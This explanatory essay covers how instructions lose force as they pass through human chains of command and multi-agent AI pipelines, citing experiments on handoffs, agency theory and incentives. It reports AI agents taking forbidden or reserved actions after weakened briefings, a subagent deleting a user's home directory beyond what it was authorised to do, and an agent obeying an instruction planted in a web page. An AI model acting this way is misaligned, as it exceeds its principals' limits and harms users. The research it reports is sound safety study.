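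Bartlett thought his method could either understate or overstate how much a message changes in everyday retelling. People in an experiment take more care than usual, he wrote, so everyday retelling should change a message more. But he was also certain that experimental conditions strongly encourage people to shorten what they have read. Ost and Costall argue that he overstated his results when he wrote that remembering is hardly ever exact. His own book describes a Swazi herdsman who could rapidly recall the exact details of cattle sales. Bartlett explained such feats by the interests of the person remembering. By the same reasoning, the finance department is unlikely to forget the $500 limit, but the clerks are the ones who have to apply it.

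Asking for accuracy helps somewhat. In the experiment with eighty students, students in half the chains wrote as if giving a statement to a police officer, and the rest wrote as if telling a friend. The "police" versions kept 25% of the details and 64% of the themes, compared with 20% and 55% for the "friend" versions. The advantage in details had disappeared by the fourth person. The strict instructions improved only the hitchhiker story, not the ghost story, which readers found much harder to follow. A head who insists that people repeat her rules exactly will probably gain little if they don't understand the rules.

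### Does only 20% of a message reach the shop floor?

Nobody can estimate a firm's losses from laboratory experiments, because the share of a message that survives in them depends so much on the material and the instructions. Management trainers often quote a seemingly direct measurement of those losses, that only 20% of what a board of directors sends down through five levels of management reaches the workers. A page of teaching notes, *some important facts about communication* (2015), gives a typical version, in which vice-presidents lose 37% of the information, general supervisors 44%, plant managers 60% and general foremen 70%. The notes credit "another study" without naming it.

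The figures appear to come from a survey of 100 companies by Savage-Lewis, a firm in Minneapolis. Ralph Nichols, an early researcher on listening, publicised them in the 1960s. The teaching notes do not explain what the messages were, how they were scored or how long the workers had to remember them. Without those details, the 20% figure is hard to interpret. Workers might have forgotten the other 80% of a message, or managers might have chosen not to pass it on.

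The claim also seems to have changed as it was repeated. According to the notes, each group loses its percentage of "what had been transmitted downward to them". If so, the foremen would end up with 0.63 × 0.56 × 0.40 × 0.30, or about 4%, and the workers below them could not have 20%. The figures make sense only as shares of the original message, with 63%, 56%, 40%, 30% and 20% surviving at successive levels.

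Read that way, they imply an average compliance fraction of about 0.72 per step, because 0.72 multiplied by itself five times is roughly 0.2. Such a loss is not absurd compared with the laboratory results, but the figure is not a reliable measurement or a sound basis for deciding how many layers a company needs. Even if it were accurate, it would not measure control. A machinist can make exactly the part the board wants without hearing the board's message, because an engineer has turned it into a drawing, and a clerk can know the head's memo by heart and still pay the $900 without asking finance.

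### Reading back, restating and structured handoffs

The simplest way to catch a mistake is for the receiver to repeat the message while the sender can still correct it. When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude, called a *readback*, and the controller listens for a mistake. In 1993 Kim Cardosi analysed more than forty hours of recordings from American control centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots made readback errors in response to fewer than 1% of the controllers' messages, and errors were more common when a message contained more pieces of information. Controllers sometimes miss these errors.

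Air traffic messages are short and standardised, and the pilot repeats them within seconds, so a refund memo would probably be passed on less accurately. In 2004, Joan Barenfanger and colleagues tested readback on less standardised messages. Hospital laboratory staff telephoned test results to wards and clinics and asked whoever answered to repeat them. They found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and could correct them before anyone treated a patient on the wrong information.

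A readback checks the words but not what the listener takes them to mean. A clerk can repeat "nothing above $500 without finance's approval" perfectly and still apply the limit to each payment, so that a customer who returns two $400 phones gets $800 without approval. The head would learn more by asking the clerk to restate the instruction in her own words and then apply it to the two phones. If the clerk gets the case wrong, the head may also discover that the wording was ambiguous.

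A listener has to know the original instruction to notice what a restatement leaves out. A team leader who has forgotten the approval rule will approve a restatement that lacks it, so the head would have to ask a few clerks for the restatement herself, or have finance ask them.

Hospitals combine restating with a fixed structure at a *handoff*, when one worker passes a task, with a message about it, to the next. When doctors change shifts, the incoming doctor may know only what the outgoing doctor passes on about a patient. In the I-PASS programme, named after its checklist, the outgoing doctor covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and what to watch for and do if things change. The incoming doctor then restates the main points and asks questions, a step called "synthesis by receiver", which is the final "S" in the name.

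In a study published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They trained junior doctors to use it and compared errors before and after, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Doctors included more of the key information in written and spoken handoffs, and the spoken ones took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

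The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so something else could have reduced the errors. But injuries that nobody could have prevented barely changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, though. The programme also included workshops, feedback from senior doctors who observed the handoffs, and a campaign to promote the method, so the checklist may account for only part of the reduction. In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported on a larger group of 32 hospitals, where harmful events related to handoffs fell by 47%. This evidence is weaker because it relies on what the doctors reported.

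The retailer could borrow the method for claims that pass from one shift to the next. A handoff form might have an "approval needed from" box that the outgoing clerk has to fill in, even when the answer is "nobody". If a clerk forgets to mention a required approval in an ordinary note, the claim looks as if it needs none, but an empty box on the form prompts the incoming clerk to ask. The form would protect only the constraints its designer thought of. If the head later orders her department to hold refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, the old form will have no box for that.

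## What happens when AI agents pass work to other AI agents?

A subagent is in much the same position as a doctor coming on shift, because it usually knows only what the orchestrator put in its message. It has not read the user's original request unless the orchestrator copied it in, and it can't see the files the orchestrator consulted. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator sees its report but not the work behind it. Giving a subagent one task therefore involves two handoffs, one in each direction.

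Designers accept this isolation because each agent then has less to read and needs fewer tools. The refund orchestrator doesn't have to send its payment subagent a hundred scanned receipts. But it also has to decide what else to leave out, and it may leave out the approval rule.

### The broken telephone

Early experiments on language models resembled Bartlett's chains. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, each time starting from the previous output. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion.

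The damage depended heavily on the set-up. Translation through French did much less harm than translation through Thai. When the researchers turned the model's randomness down almost to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds of French and then held steady. Stricter instructions also preserved more of the text. The PIMMUR paper, which sets standards for experiments that use language models to imitate groups of people, objected that telling models to be accurate changes the result of such a chain. The standard prompt here asked for all of the original meaning, so the experiment can't show what models do when nobody asks for accuracy.

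These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the models that now run most AI agents. Agents also tend to summarise a text for another agent with a different task, and rarely translate it back and forth. Tests from 2026 examine what happens to a rule when agents summarise it this way.

### A requirement that turns into a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a rule that one agent has understood survives a handoff to another. In each trial, a reviewer with the full file identified a *blocker*, a condition that somebody had to meet before the work could go ahead. The model then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a list. The executor saw the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy or the record of who had approved what. The reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 trials, so any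 loss of the rule happened later.

In one example, a company wanted to send out a vendor summary before a deadline, but its security team had not approved it. The agent handing off the work mentioned the missing approval but called it "a formality that will be completed after". The agent that received the work acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues call a blocker *deactivated* when the handoff no longer makes the action wait for it. Sometimes the model left out a necessary detail, such as who could give the approval. In other cases it still mentioned the blocker, but not as a requirement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had already named the wider problem *constraint drift* in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. The table gives the results for five kinds of handoff.

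| How the model wrote the handoff | Blocker deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the blocker over unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the text but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Put an existing plan before the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised through several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

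Repeated summarising damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A principal therefore can't estimate harm by counting damaged handoffs. An executor may be more willing to go ahead when it thinks the decision is now its own than when it has a vague summary.

The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary offices. The researchers wrote pressure into the tasks, such as a deadline or repeated assurances that the risk was low. They also told executors to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed if it contained only caveats, which made forbidden actions more likely. In the conditions with several steps, one model wrote the whole sequence of messages in a single response. The experiment does show that an agent can understand a rule perfectly and still fail to tell the next agent that the rule is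 binding.

To test whether the wording was responsible, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to executors in two set-ups. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of these 128 runs. The researchers then restored four pieces of information: that the work must stop, which condition was unmet, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell to 0%, and the share of executors that recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

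Most of the effect came from the instruction to stop. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only a stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4%. For example, to tell its payment subagent what to do about a missing approval, an orchestrator can write "Do not pay this claim until finance approves it" rather than only "finance has not approved this claim."

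### Why a correct result can hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues also left the same 64 handoffs unchanged and told the executors to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker. Scoring only the final action would have missed nearly all of these faulty handoffs.

An error in an orchestrator's note can cause harm later, even if the first subagent to read it acts correctly. Suppose the note calls finance's approval a formality, but the payment subagent checks with finance anyway and correctly holds a $900 refund. The head sees no unauthorised payment, so she has no reason to look further. The next morning, an AI agent on the customer desk reads the note and promises the customer a refund, or an orchestrator uses the note as the model for a new batch of claims. If that batch goes to a subagent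 that doesn't check with finance, the department will pay claims without approval. To find the error beforehand, the head would have to compare the note with her order, even for claims that were handled correctly.

### Do stronger models lose less?

An agent must also pass on what it discovers during the work, because leaving something out can make a system too strict or too lax. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with the identity checks that banks make on customers. In one task, a customer's name matches that of a politician on a watch list, but the date of birth and nationality differ. If the agent that finds the mismatch doesn't report it, the agent that makes the decision will refer an innocent customer for investigation. In another task, an agent finds a hidden owner whom the bank should screen, and leaving this out of the report lets a risky customer through.

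Li and Wang ran 100 variants of these tasks with one agent doing everything, with a pipeline of three agents, and with an orchestrator and subagents. They counted a fact as lost if it was missing from every handoff between the agent that found it and the agent that needed it. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts that had to cross two handoffs (56%), and the orchestrated system lost 22 of 26 (85%). The single agent had no handoffs, so it could not lose facts this way. The orchestrated system found 26 facts, compared with the single agent's 16, but only four reached the agent that needed them.

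With gpt-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 facts (3%) and the orchestrated system lost 1 of 18 (6%). These low rates are only weak evidence that better models will solve the problem, because with so few facts the true rates could plausibly be as high as 17% and 27%. Both models are also well behind the current ones, and only 8 of the 596 main runs met the benchmark's full standard, so the results are thin evidence about any system that a bank would put in charge of its checks.

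Sun and colleagues' results don't show a simple trend either. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than gpt-4.1-mini, deactivated the blocker in 2.9% of its 68 episodes when it answered directly, but in 17.6% when it reasoned at length first. Across the models they tested, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 70.4%.

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that includes a stronger model. It has 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves other actions for later approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has a tool for faxing it. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it, so the only reason to overstep is to finish the job. The researchers compared a single agent with networks of two, four or eight peers, and with hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors divided the work among two to eight workers.

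Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, peer networks in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also finished more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for peer networks. Violations rose with each added level of supervisors, from 2.7% of tasks with one level to 11.7% with two and 19.8% with three. Adding peers had almost no effect, so the number of agents can't be the cause. But deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, and the test can't separate their effects from the effect of depth itself.

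Xu and colleagues blame the supervisors' restatements of the request, because the workers holding the tools see the user's limits only in paraphrase. Their figures fit this explanation poorly for some models. With Qwen3.7 Plus and three levels of supervisors, workers took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks. Yet a language model that read the full transcripts judged that the constraint had reached the acting worker weakened, or not at all, in only 1.3%. Compared with human raters, this judge missed about one such loss in six, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the workers that took a reserved action had apparently received the rule and broken it. Perhaps a worker with one small piece of a task, and a tool that would complete it, gives less weight to a limit on the task as a whole.

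GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2026, showed the opposite pattern. In all-Sol teams, the constraint was weak or missing in 44.7% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. The judge placed 92% of Sol's losses at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the task. But Sol's workers still mostly refrained from reserved actions, which its hierarchies took in only 1.0% of tasks.

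Hierarchies with Sol in charge of Nano workers took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for hierarchies made up only of Sol and about 9.4% for those made up only of Nano. Sol's briefings left out limits that Sol would have respected, and Nano was not cautious enough to make up for the omissions. Companies have a financial reason to build such mixed teams, because the expensive model does only the planning. A company that tested Sol alone, or even a whole team of Sols, would miss this problem.

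Something similar can happen outside a benchmark. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and one of its subagents deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. The permissions were therefore at fault, in addition to any problem with the briefing.

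The low losses of gpt-4.1-mini are a poor guide to the strongest current models. Sol, the strongest model in these tests, wrote worse briefings than Nano but showed more restraint in carrying them out. Models released since may brief their subagents better, but doing better on other tasks isn't enough to show that they do.

### Not sent, wrongly selected or wrongly used

When a subagent breaks a rule, it helps to know whether the rule could have reached it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes between a message format that can't carry the necessary information, a sender that picks the wrong information, and a receiver that makes poor use of what it gets. The paper includes a test for each, using puzzles whose correct answers can be calculated exactly.

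Suppose one refund subagent can see which of two phones a customer bought, and another can see which of the two came back. If each reports only the probability that the phones match, both will correctly answer 50%, and the orchestrator still can't tell whether they do. It could tell if the subagents named the phones. In a similar puzzle about product specifications, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probabilities by the best available rule and got 44 of 60 cases right. When the agents passed on the specifications themselves, the receiving model got all 60 right. The agents' probabilities had been correct, so the errors came from reporting only probabilities, and more careful agents would not have helped.

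Agents were worse at choosing what to send when they didn't know what the receiver needed. One agent held a table of up to 64 entries, another had a question about a single entry, and the message could contain only 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). When the agent with the table sent its message without knowing the question, the team answered 74 of 100 questions. When the agent with the question spoke first, the team answered all 100. A compressed copy of the whole table also fitted into the message and worked just as well as asking first. Asking first didn't always work, because a small Gemma model left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

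Finally, an agent can receive everything it needs and still get the answer wrong. A model with 27 billion parameters received the whole of a compressed 1,024-entry table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when it had more room to reason.

The distinction helps interpret the other experiments. In the bank, the agents were free to write the facts down but never included them in a message, so the senders chose badly what to pass on. Sun's executors often received the subject of a rule without the instruction to stop. Qwen's workers seem to have received the whole rule and used it badly, so a longer briefing would probably do little for them. For a team led by Sol, a better briefing is the obvious first thing to try.

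### Working out the loss along a chain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a simple formula for a chain of AI agents. If each handoff loses a share ε of the principal's intention, then the share lost after k handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The fraction of the intention that survives each handoff, 1 − ε, is the same as Williamson's compliance fraction, α. If ε is 3%, 14.1% of the intention is lost after five handoffs (1 − 0.97^5) and 26.3% after ten. The book uses 3% as an illustration, not as a measurement.

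*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates a comparable rate from 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in which other researchers had labelled the failures. It examines whether runs with more handoffs went wrong more often, and estimates that 6.1% of briefings lead to work that doesn't match what the sender asked for. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure in five handoffs is 27%. The estimate depends almost entirely on one of the systems in the data. It may also be too high, because a run that is already failing tends to repeat steps and produce extra handoffs.

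He's figure is the probability that a briefing goes wrong, whereas the book's ε is a share of the intention. The same arithmetic works for both, but the results mean different things. In a refund department, a 14.1% loss could mean that every task comes out slightly wrong, or that most are perfect and about one in seven is useless.

The formula also underestimates the share of losses that happen at the first handoff. If ε were the same at each of three handoffs, only about a third of losses would happen at the first, but in the three-level hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested, 71.9% did. Depth also didn't consistently increase the share of tasks in which the constraint was lost, even though violations rose sharply. Removing a middle layer of agents without changing the first briefing may therefore recover very little of what the leader intended.

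The formula also leaves out what the last agent does with a damaged message. Sol's hierarchies often lost the constraint but seldom violated it. As in a human hierarchy, the multiplication holds only if nobody further down can consult the original request.

For now, long chains are uncommon, at least in programming. He also examined 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agent started a subagent in only 7.8% of them, and no subagent started another. Most of the practical benefit would therefore come from reducing ε at that single briefing.

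### Which repairs work?

The data governance book recommends that each agent pass on no more authority than it received. Xu and colleagues built such a system, in which permissions travelled down the hierarchy with the task, and each agent could narrow them but never widen them. They compared it with a system that kept the permissions outside the hierarchy. In that system, a separate AI agent read the user's original request and marked each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. The system then checked every pending action against these rules, whatever the supervisors had told the workers.

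Passing permissions down the chain eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the tasks required and reduced task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors couldn't foresee what their workers would need, so they withheld too many permissions. For example, a refund orchestrator might permit payments only to bank cards, leaving a customer who paid by bank transfer waiting indefinitely.

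Checks against the original request don't depend on the handoff that failed. They reduced reserved actions with every model and blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. Overall completion fell by only 1.6 points, and the checks increased the workers' token use by 6.6% to 19.3%. But the experiment automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the main results don't show how a manager would cope with the interruptions.

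An easier repair is to make the orchestrator list the requirements, as the I-PASS checklist does for doctors. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of handoff on small planning tasks. Only the orchestrator read the request, which contained two firm requirements among preferences and irrelevant sentences. Two worker agents made proposals, and another agent combined them into a decision. In the most elaborate version, the orchestrator turned each requirement into a rule, and ordinary code checked the decision against it. The table covers only runs in which nobody interfered with the messages. In the remaining runs, the system made no final decision.

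| Handoff and check | Qwen3-8B: broke a requirement / met them all | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 62.5% / 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Itemised list, no check | 56.2% / 43.8% | 2.8% / 97.2% | 8.3% / 91.7% |
| Itemised list, checked by a language model | 18.8% / 35.4% | 0% / 100% | 5.6% / 91.7% |
| Rules checked by code | 14.6% / 47.9% | 11.1% / 63.9% | 16.7% / 77.8% |

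Itemising alone hardly helped Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three models. Either kind of check prevented most of the bad decisions, but mainly by making the system give up. The gap between free text and an itemised list widened when an extra model shortened the handoff. The system then broke a requirement in 75.0% of runs with free text, while the rate with a list stayed at 56.2%.

The other two models did very well with a plain list, and checking by code made their results worse. They sometimes turned a requirement into the wrong rule, and the code enforced it. With gpt-oss-20b, 22.2% of runs failed because the orchestrator didn't produce a usable set of rules. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost relative of Sol, broke no requirement in 12 tasks with a plain list and one in 12 with rules checked by code, though 12 tasks are too few to show which method works better.

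A check written in code can enforce only the rule it is given. When Chen and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and gave them to Qwen3-8B's system, it broke no requirement in any undisturbed run, although it still gave up on 39.6% of them. For the refund department, a check in the payment system is attractive because it requires finance's approval however the agents are briefed. But if the orchestrator has written the rule as "no single payment above $500", the code will approve two payments of $400 to the customer with the two phones. Chen and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the extracted rules before an agent does anything it can't undo, a step they did not test. The head would have to read the rule only once, but to catch this error she would have to think of a case like the customer with two phones.

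## How do a delegate's own aims and discretion change the work?

A clerk may pay a doubtful claim without looking at the receipt, even when the head's order is clear, because checking would take ten minutes, the head will probably never find out, and the clerk wants to go home. Economists study this problem in *agency theory*. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the cost of delegating to someone with her own interests into three parts. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends on controlling the delegate, including audits, budgets, operating rules and pay schemes. *Bonding costs* are what the delegate spends on reassuring the principal, as when a clerk stays late to photograph returned goods. *Residual loss* is the value the principal still loses despite this spending.

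Suppose careless refunds cost the retailer $10,000 a month. An auditor who costs $3,000 reduces the loss to $4,000, and the clerks' photographs, which take $500 worth of their evening time, reduce it to $3,000. Agency costs are then $6,500 a month ($3,000 for the auditor, $500 for the photographs and $3,000 in remaining losses). A second auditor at the same price would have to prevent every remaining mistake just to cover her cost, so the head is better off accepting the remaining loss.

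Jensen and Meckling wrote mainly about shareholders and managers, but they thought such costs arose at every level of management and even between equals, such as the two of them writing an article together.

The head needs an auditor because she can see results more easily than effort. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, *hidden action*, in 1979. The principal observes an outcome Y, such as the money that a clerk's checks save, but not the effort e behind it, so she can pay only according to Y. In the notation of *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026), she chooses a pay schedule s and a level of effort e to maximise her own expected utility,

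E[u_P(Y − s(Y)) | e],

while making sure that the delegate will take the job:

E[u_A(s(Y)) | e] − c(e) ≥ ū_A.

c(e) is the burden of effort e on the delegate, and ū_A is what she could get elsewhere. The effort e must also be the one she would choose for herself under that pay schedule, because nobody can see whether she keeps a promise to work harder.

Outcomes also depend on luck. A clerk's error count will rise if a supplier mislabels a batch of boxes. If her pay depends on errors, she will want a higher average wage to compensate for that risk. Holmström showed that the principal benefits from any extra measurement that adds information about effort. If every other clerk's errors rose in the same week, the mislabelled boxes were probably the cause, and the head can allow for that.

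### Formal and real authority

The head has the right to decide every refund, but her clerks know the cases. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each investigate a problem before the superior decides. If the head learns enough, she chooses the option she prefers. If only the clerk does, the head accepts the clerk's proposal because she has no better information.

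If the head informs herself with probability E and the clerk with probability e, the clerk's proposal decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. If the head informs herself in 20% of cases, research that raises e by ten percentage points raises the clerk's chance of deciding the matter by eight points. If the head informs herself in 80% of cases, the same research raises it by only two points, and the clerk may not bother. Giving clerks more real authority therefore encourages initiative, but the head loses some control because clerks propose what they prefer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out a paradox in the model, which is that a principal may get a better-informed delegate by staying uninformed herself, because the delegate can then trust her not to interfere.

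Real authority can also shift without anyone intending it. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and multiple superiors among the factors that affect how much real authority subordinates have. When the head goes from directing ten clerks to a hundred, she looks into a smaller share of the cases and approves more proposals unread. Much the same happens if an AI agent reads the claims and sends her a recommendation for each. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can steer the person who formally decides, as *Behavioural feasible set* notes.

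### Rewarding speed and hoping for accuracy

Delegates' interests depend partly on what their principal rewards. The management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" describes an insurance company whose managers wanted accurate payments. They measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers who were overpaid didn't complain. The managers also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days, so a clerk who wrote to a doctor to clear up a doubtful claim made the figures worse. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

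Holmström and Milgrom worked out how large this distortion can get in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a delegate divides her effort between tasks, and the burden on her depends only on her total effort. She will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and will divide it however the principal likes.

In the refund department, a clerk might spend t_s hours a day on speed and t_a hours on accuracy. The head can measure speed but not accuracy, so she pays a wage w plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of speed. The clerk's gain is

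w + b·t_s − C(t_s + t_a),

where C is the cost of her total effort. If she moves an hour from accuracy to speed, C stays the same and her pay rises by b. The same is true of the next hour, so even a bonus of one cent leads her to cut accuracy to zero.

Suppose she willingly works six hours a day, and working T hours instead costs her (T − 6)² dollars in discomfort. Suppose also that a day's work is worth 10 × t_s × t_a dollars to the retailer, so neither speed nor accuracy has any value without the other.

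| Pay scheme | Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Value to the retailer, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 3 | 3 | $90 |
| $2 an hour extra for speed | 7 | 0 | $0 |
| $2 an hour extra for both | 3.5 | 3.5 | $122.50 |

With the speed bonus, the clerk works an hour longer and produces nothing of value. Rewarding both speed and accuracy would be best, but the head would first need a way to measure accuracy. Holmström and Milgrom prove that without one, a fixed wage beats any bonus for speed when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the clerk doesn't mind risk.

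Tasks usually compete less completely than this. For a clerk who doesn't mind risk, the general version of the model gives a best bonus of

b = B_s − B_a × d,

where B_s and B_a are the values of one more hour of speed and of accuracy, and d is the time that each extra hour of speed takes away from accuracy. If those hours are worth $20 and $30, and an hour of speed takes half an hour from accuracy, the head should pay $5. If it takes 45 minutes, the formula gives −$2.50, and she shouldn't reward speed at all. If working quickly makes it easier to be accurate, perhaps because the details are still fresh, d is negative and the bonus should be more than $20.

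Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks to different people, so that one clerk earns a bonus for processing claims while another, on a fixed wage, checks them. If the head can make only a few checks, *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) recommends dividing them among the tasks according to how strongly the delegate is tempted to neglect each one.

Holmström and Milgrom use the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, which a field experiment in Kenya tested. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer followed 100 primary schools and published the results in 2010. In 50 of the schools, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school's pupils did well in exams. In the second year, pupils in these schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams that counted towards the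 prizes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. They did no better on an exam that didn't count. Their teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but held more exam-preparation sessions. The gains did not last after the prizes stopped.

The teachers put their extra effort into improving the measured results, as the theory predicts, but their other work didn't decline sharply. They seem to have added the preparation sessions to what they already did, so the burden of their work probably didn't depend only on their total effort.

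Even a reward for the right thing may not improve the work. In randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where trying harder could produce better work (Ho, 2015, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*). A bonus for accurate refunds would similarly do little if most errors came from illegible receipts.

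### What do people do when nobody is watching?

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described a different source of discretion in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and their rules are often vague or conflicting. They cope by inventing routines and shortcuts, and Lipsky argued that these effectively become the policy the public experiences. If the clerks can't check every receipt within two days, they might check only those for electronics. The retailer then has a policy of not checking receipts for clothes, though no manager chose it. Even a clerk who cares only about what the head wants would have to choose which checks to skip.

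Many delegates care about doing their work well. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates used surveys of American federal employees, observers' records of police patrols, and other data to study whether public officials work as they should. They found that most did, and that supervision mattered much less than the officials' own attitudes to the work and the example of their colleagues. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because employees may exaggerate how hard they work, and the police officers may have worked harder because an observer was with them.

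Employees at a telephone fundraising company had an incentive to report donations that nobody had promised. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how often the company appeared to check reported donations. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them.

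The random checks in Calvo and Wellisz's model would therefore keep some of the head's clerks honest and make little difference to others. A speed bonus is riskier, because even clerks who check receipts without supervision would have a reason to stop checking.

### Loss without a conflict of interest

Agency costs can arise even when the delegate is an AI agent, which has no wage to protect and no desire to work less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an imaginary case in which a manufacturer authorises an AI agent to reorder supplies. One vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

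Only the vendor acted out of self-interest. The manufacturer's instructions were incomplete because they didn't cover web pages that contain commands for the agent. The agent relied on a page its principal never saw, and the principal could see the orders but not the reasoning behind them. The book argues that incomplete instructions, unseen inputs and hidden actions can each produce residual loss without any conflict of interest. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds stale memory and conflicting policies to these causes. For example, a refund agent might keep applying a stored $1,000 approval limit after the head has lowered it to $500.

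Researchers can test for such losses without deciding whether an AI agent wants anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) treats a personal shopping agent as a system that turns information about its user into recommendations. If the agent recommends more expensive products on average when the user's data suggest wealth, the user loses money much as she would with a salesman on commission.

Since a pay rise can't improve an AI agent's work, the data governance book concludes that the principal has to rely on monitoring and on limits built into the agent. It writes the cost per action of using an agent as

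T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. If c exceeds h, total cost is lowest when a is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose reviewing a refund costs $1 and β is 1.5. If the expected harm h is 30 cents, the head should leave 78% of refunds unreviewed, at an average cost of about 73 cents per refund. Leaving them all unreviewed would cost 75 cents per refund, only about 2 cents more. If h is 80 cents, she should leave only 8% unreviewed, and reviewing none would cost $2 per refund. Nobody has measured h or β in a real deployment, so a manager can use the model to see which quantities to estimate, but not to decide where to set the limit.

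### Filling the gaps in an instruction

People also work from incomplete instructions, and usually manage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by comparing instructions with contracts, which can't cover everything that might happen. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later turns up in her path. She will walk around it, because law and custom add an unwritten term to the contract. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

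Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligning AI will require systems that can consult a community's norms, as people do. They don't recommend programming in a list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, if a robot is carrying boxes of equipment that doctors urgently need, a vase in its path hardly matters.

Their 2018 article describes a robot that has no information except its reward. A current language model has learned about vases, manners and liability from an enormous amount of text, and some models seem to use that knowledge. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's workers mostly kept to the user's limits even when their briefings had weakened or omitted them.

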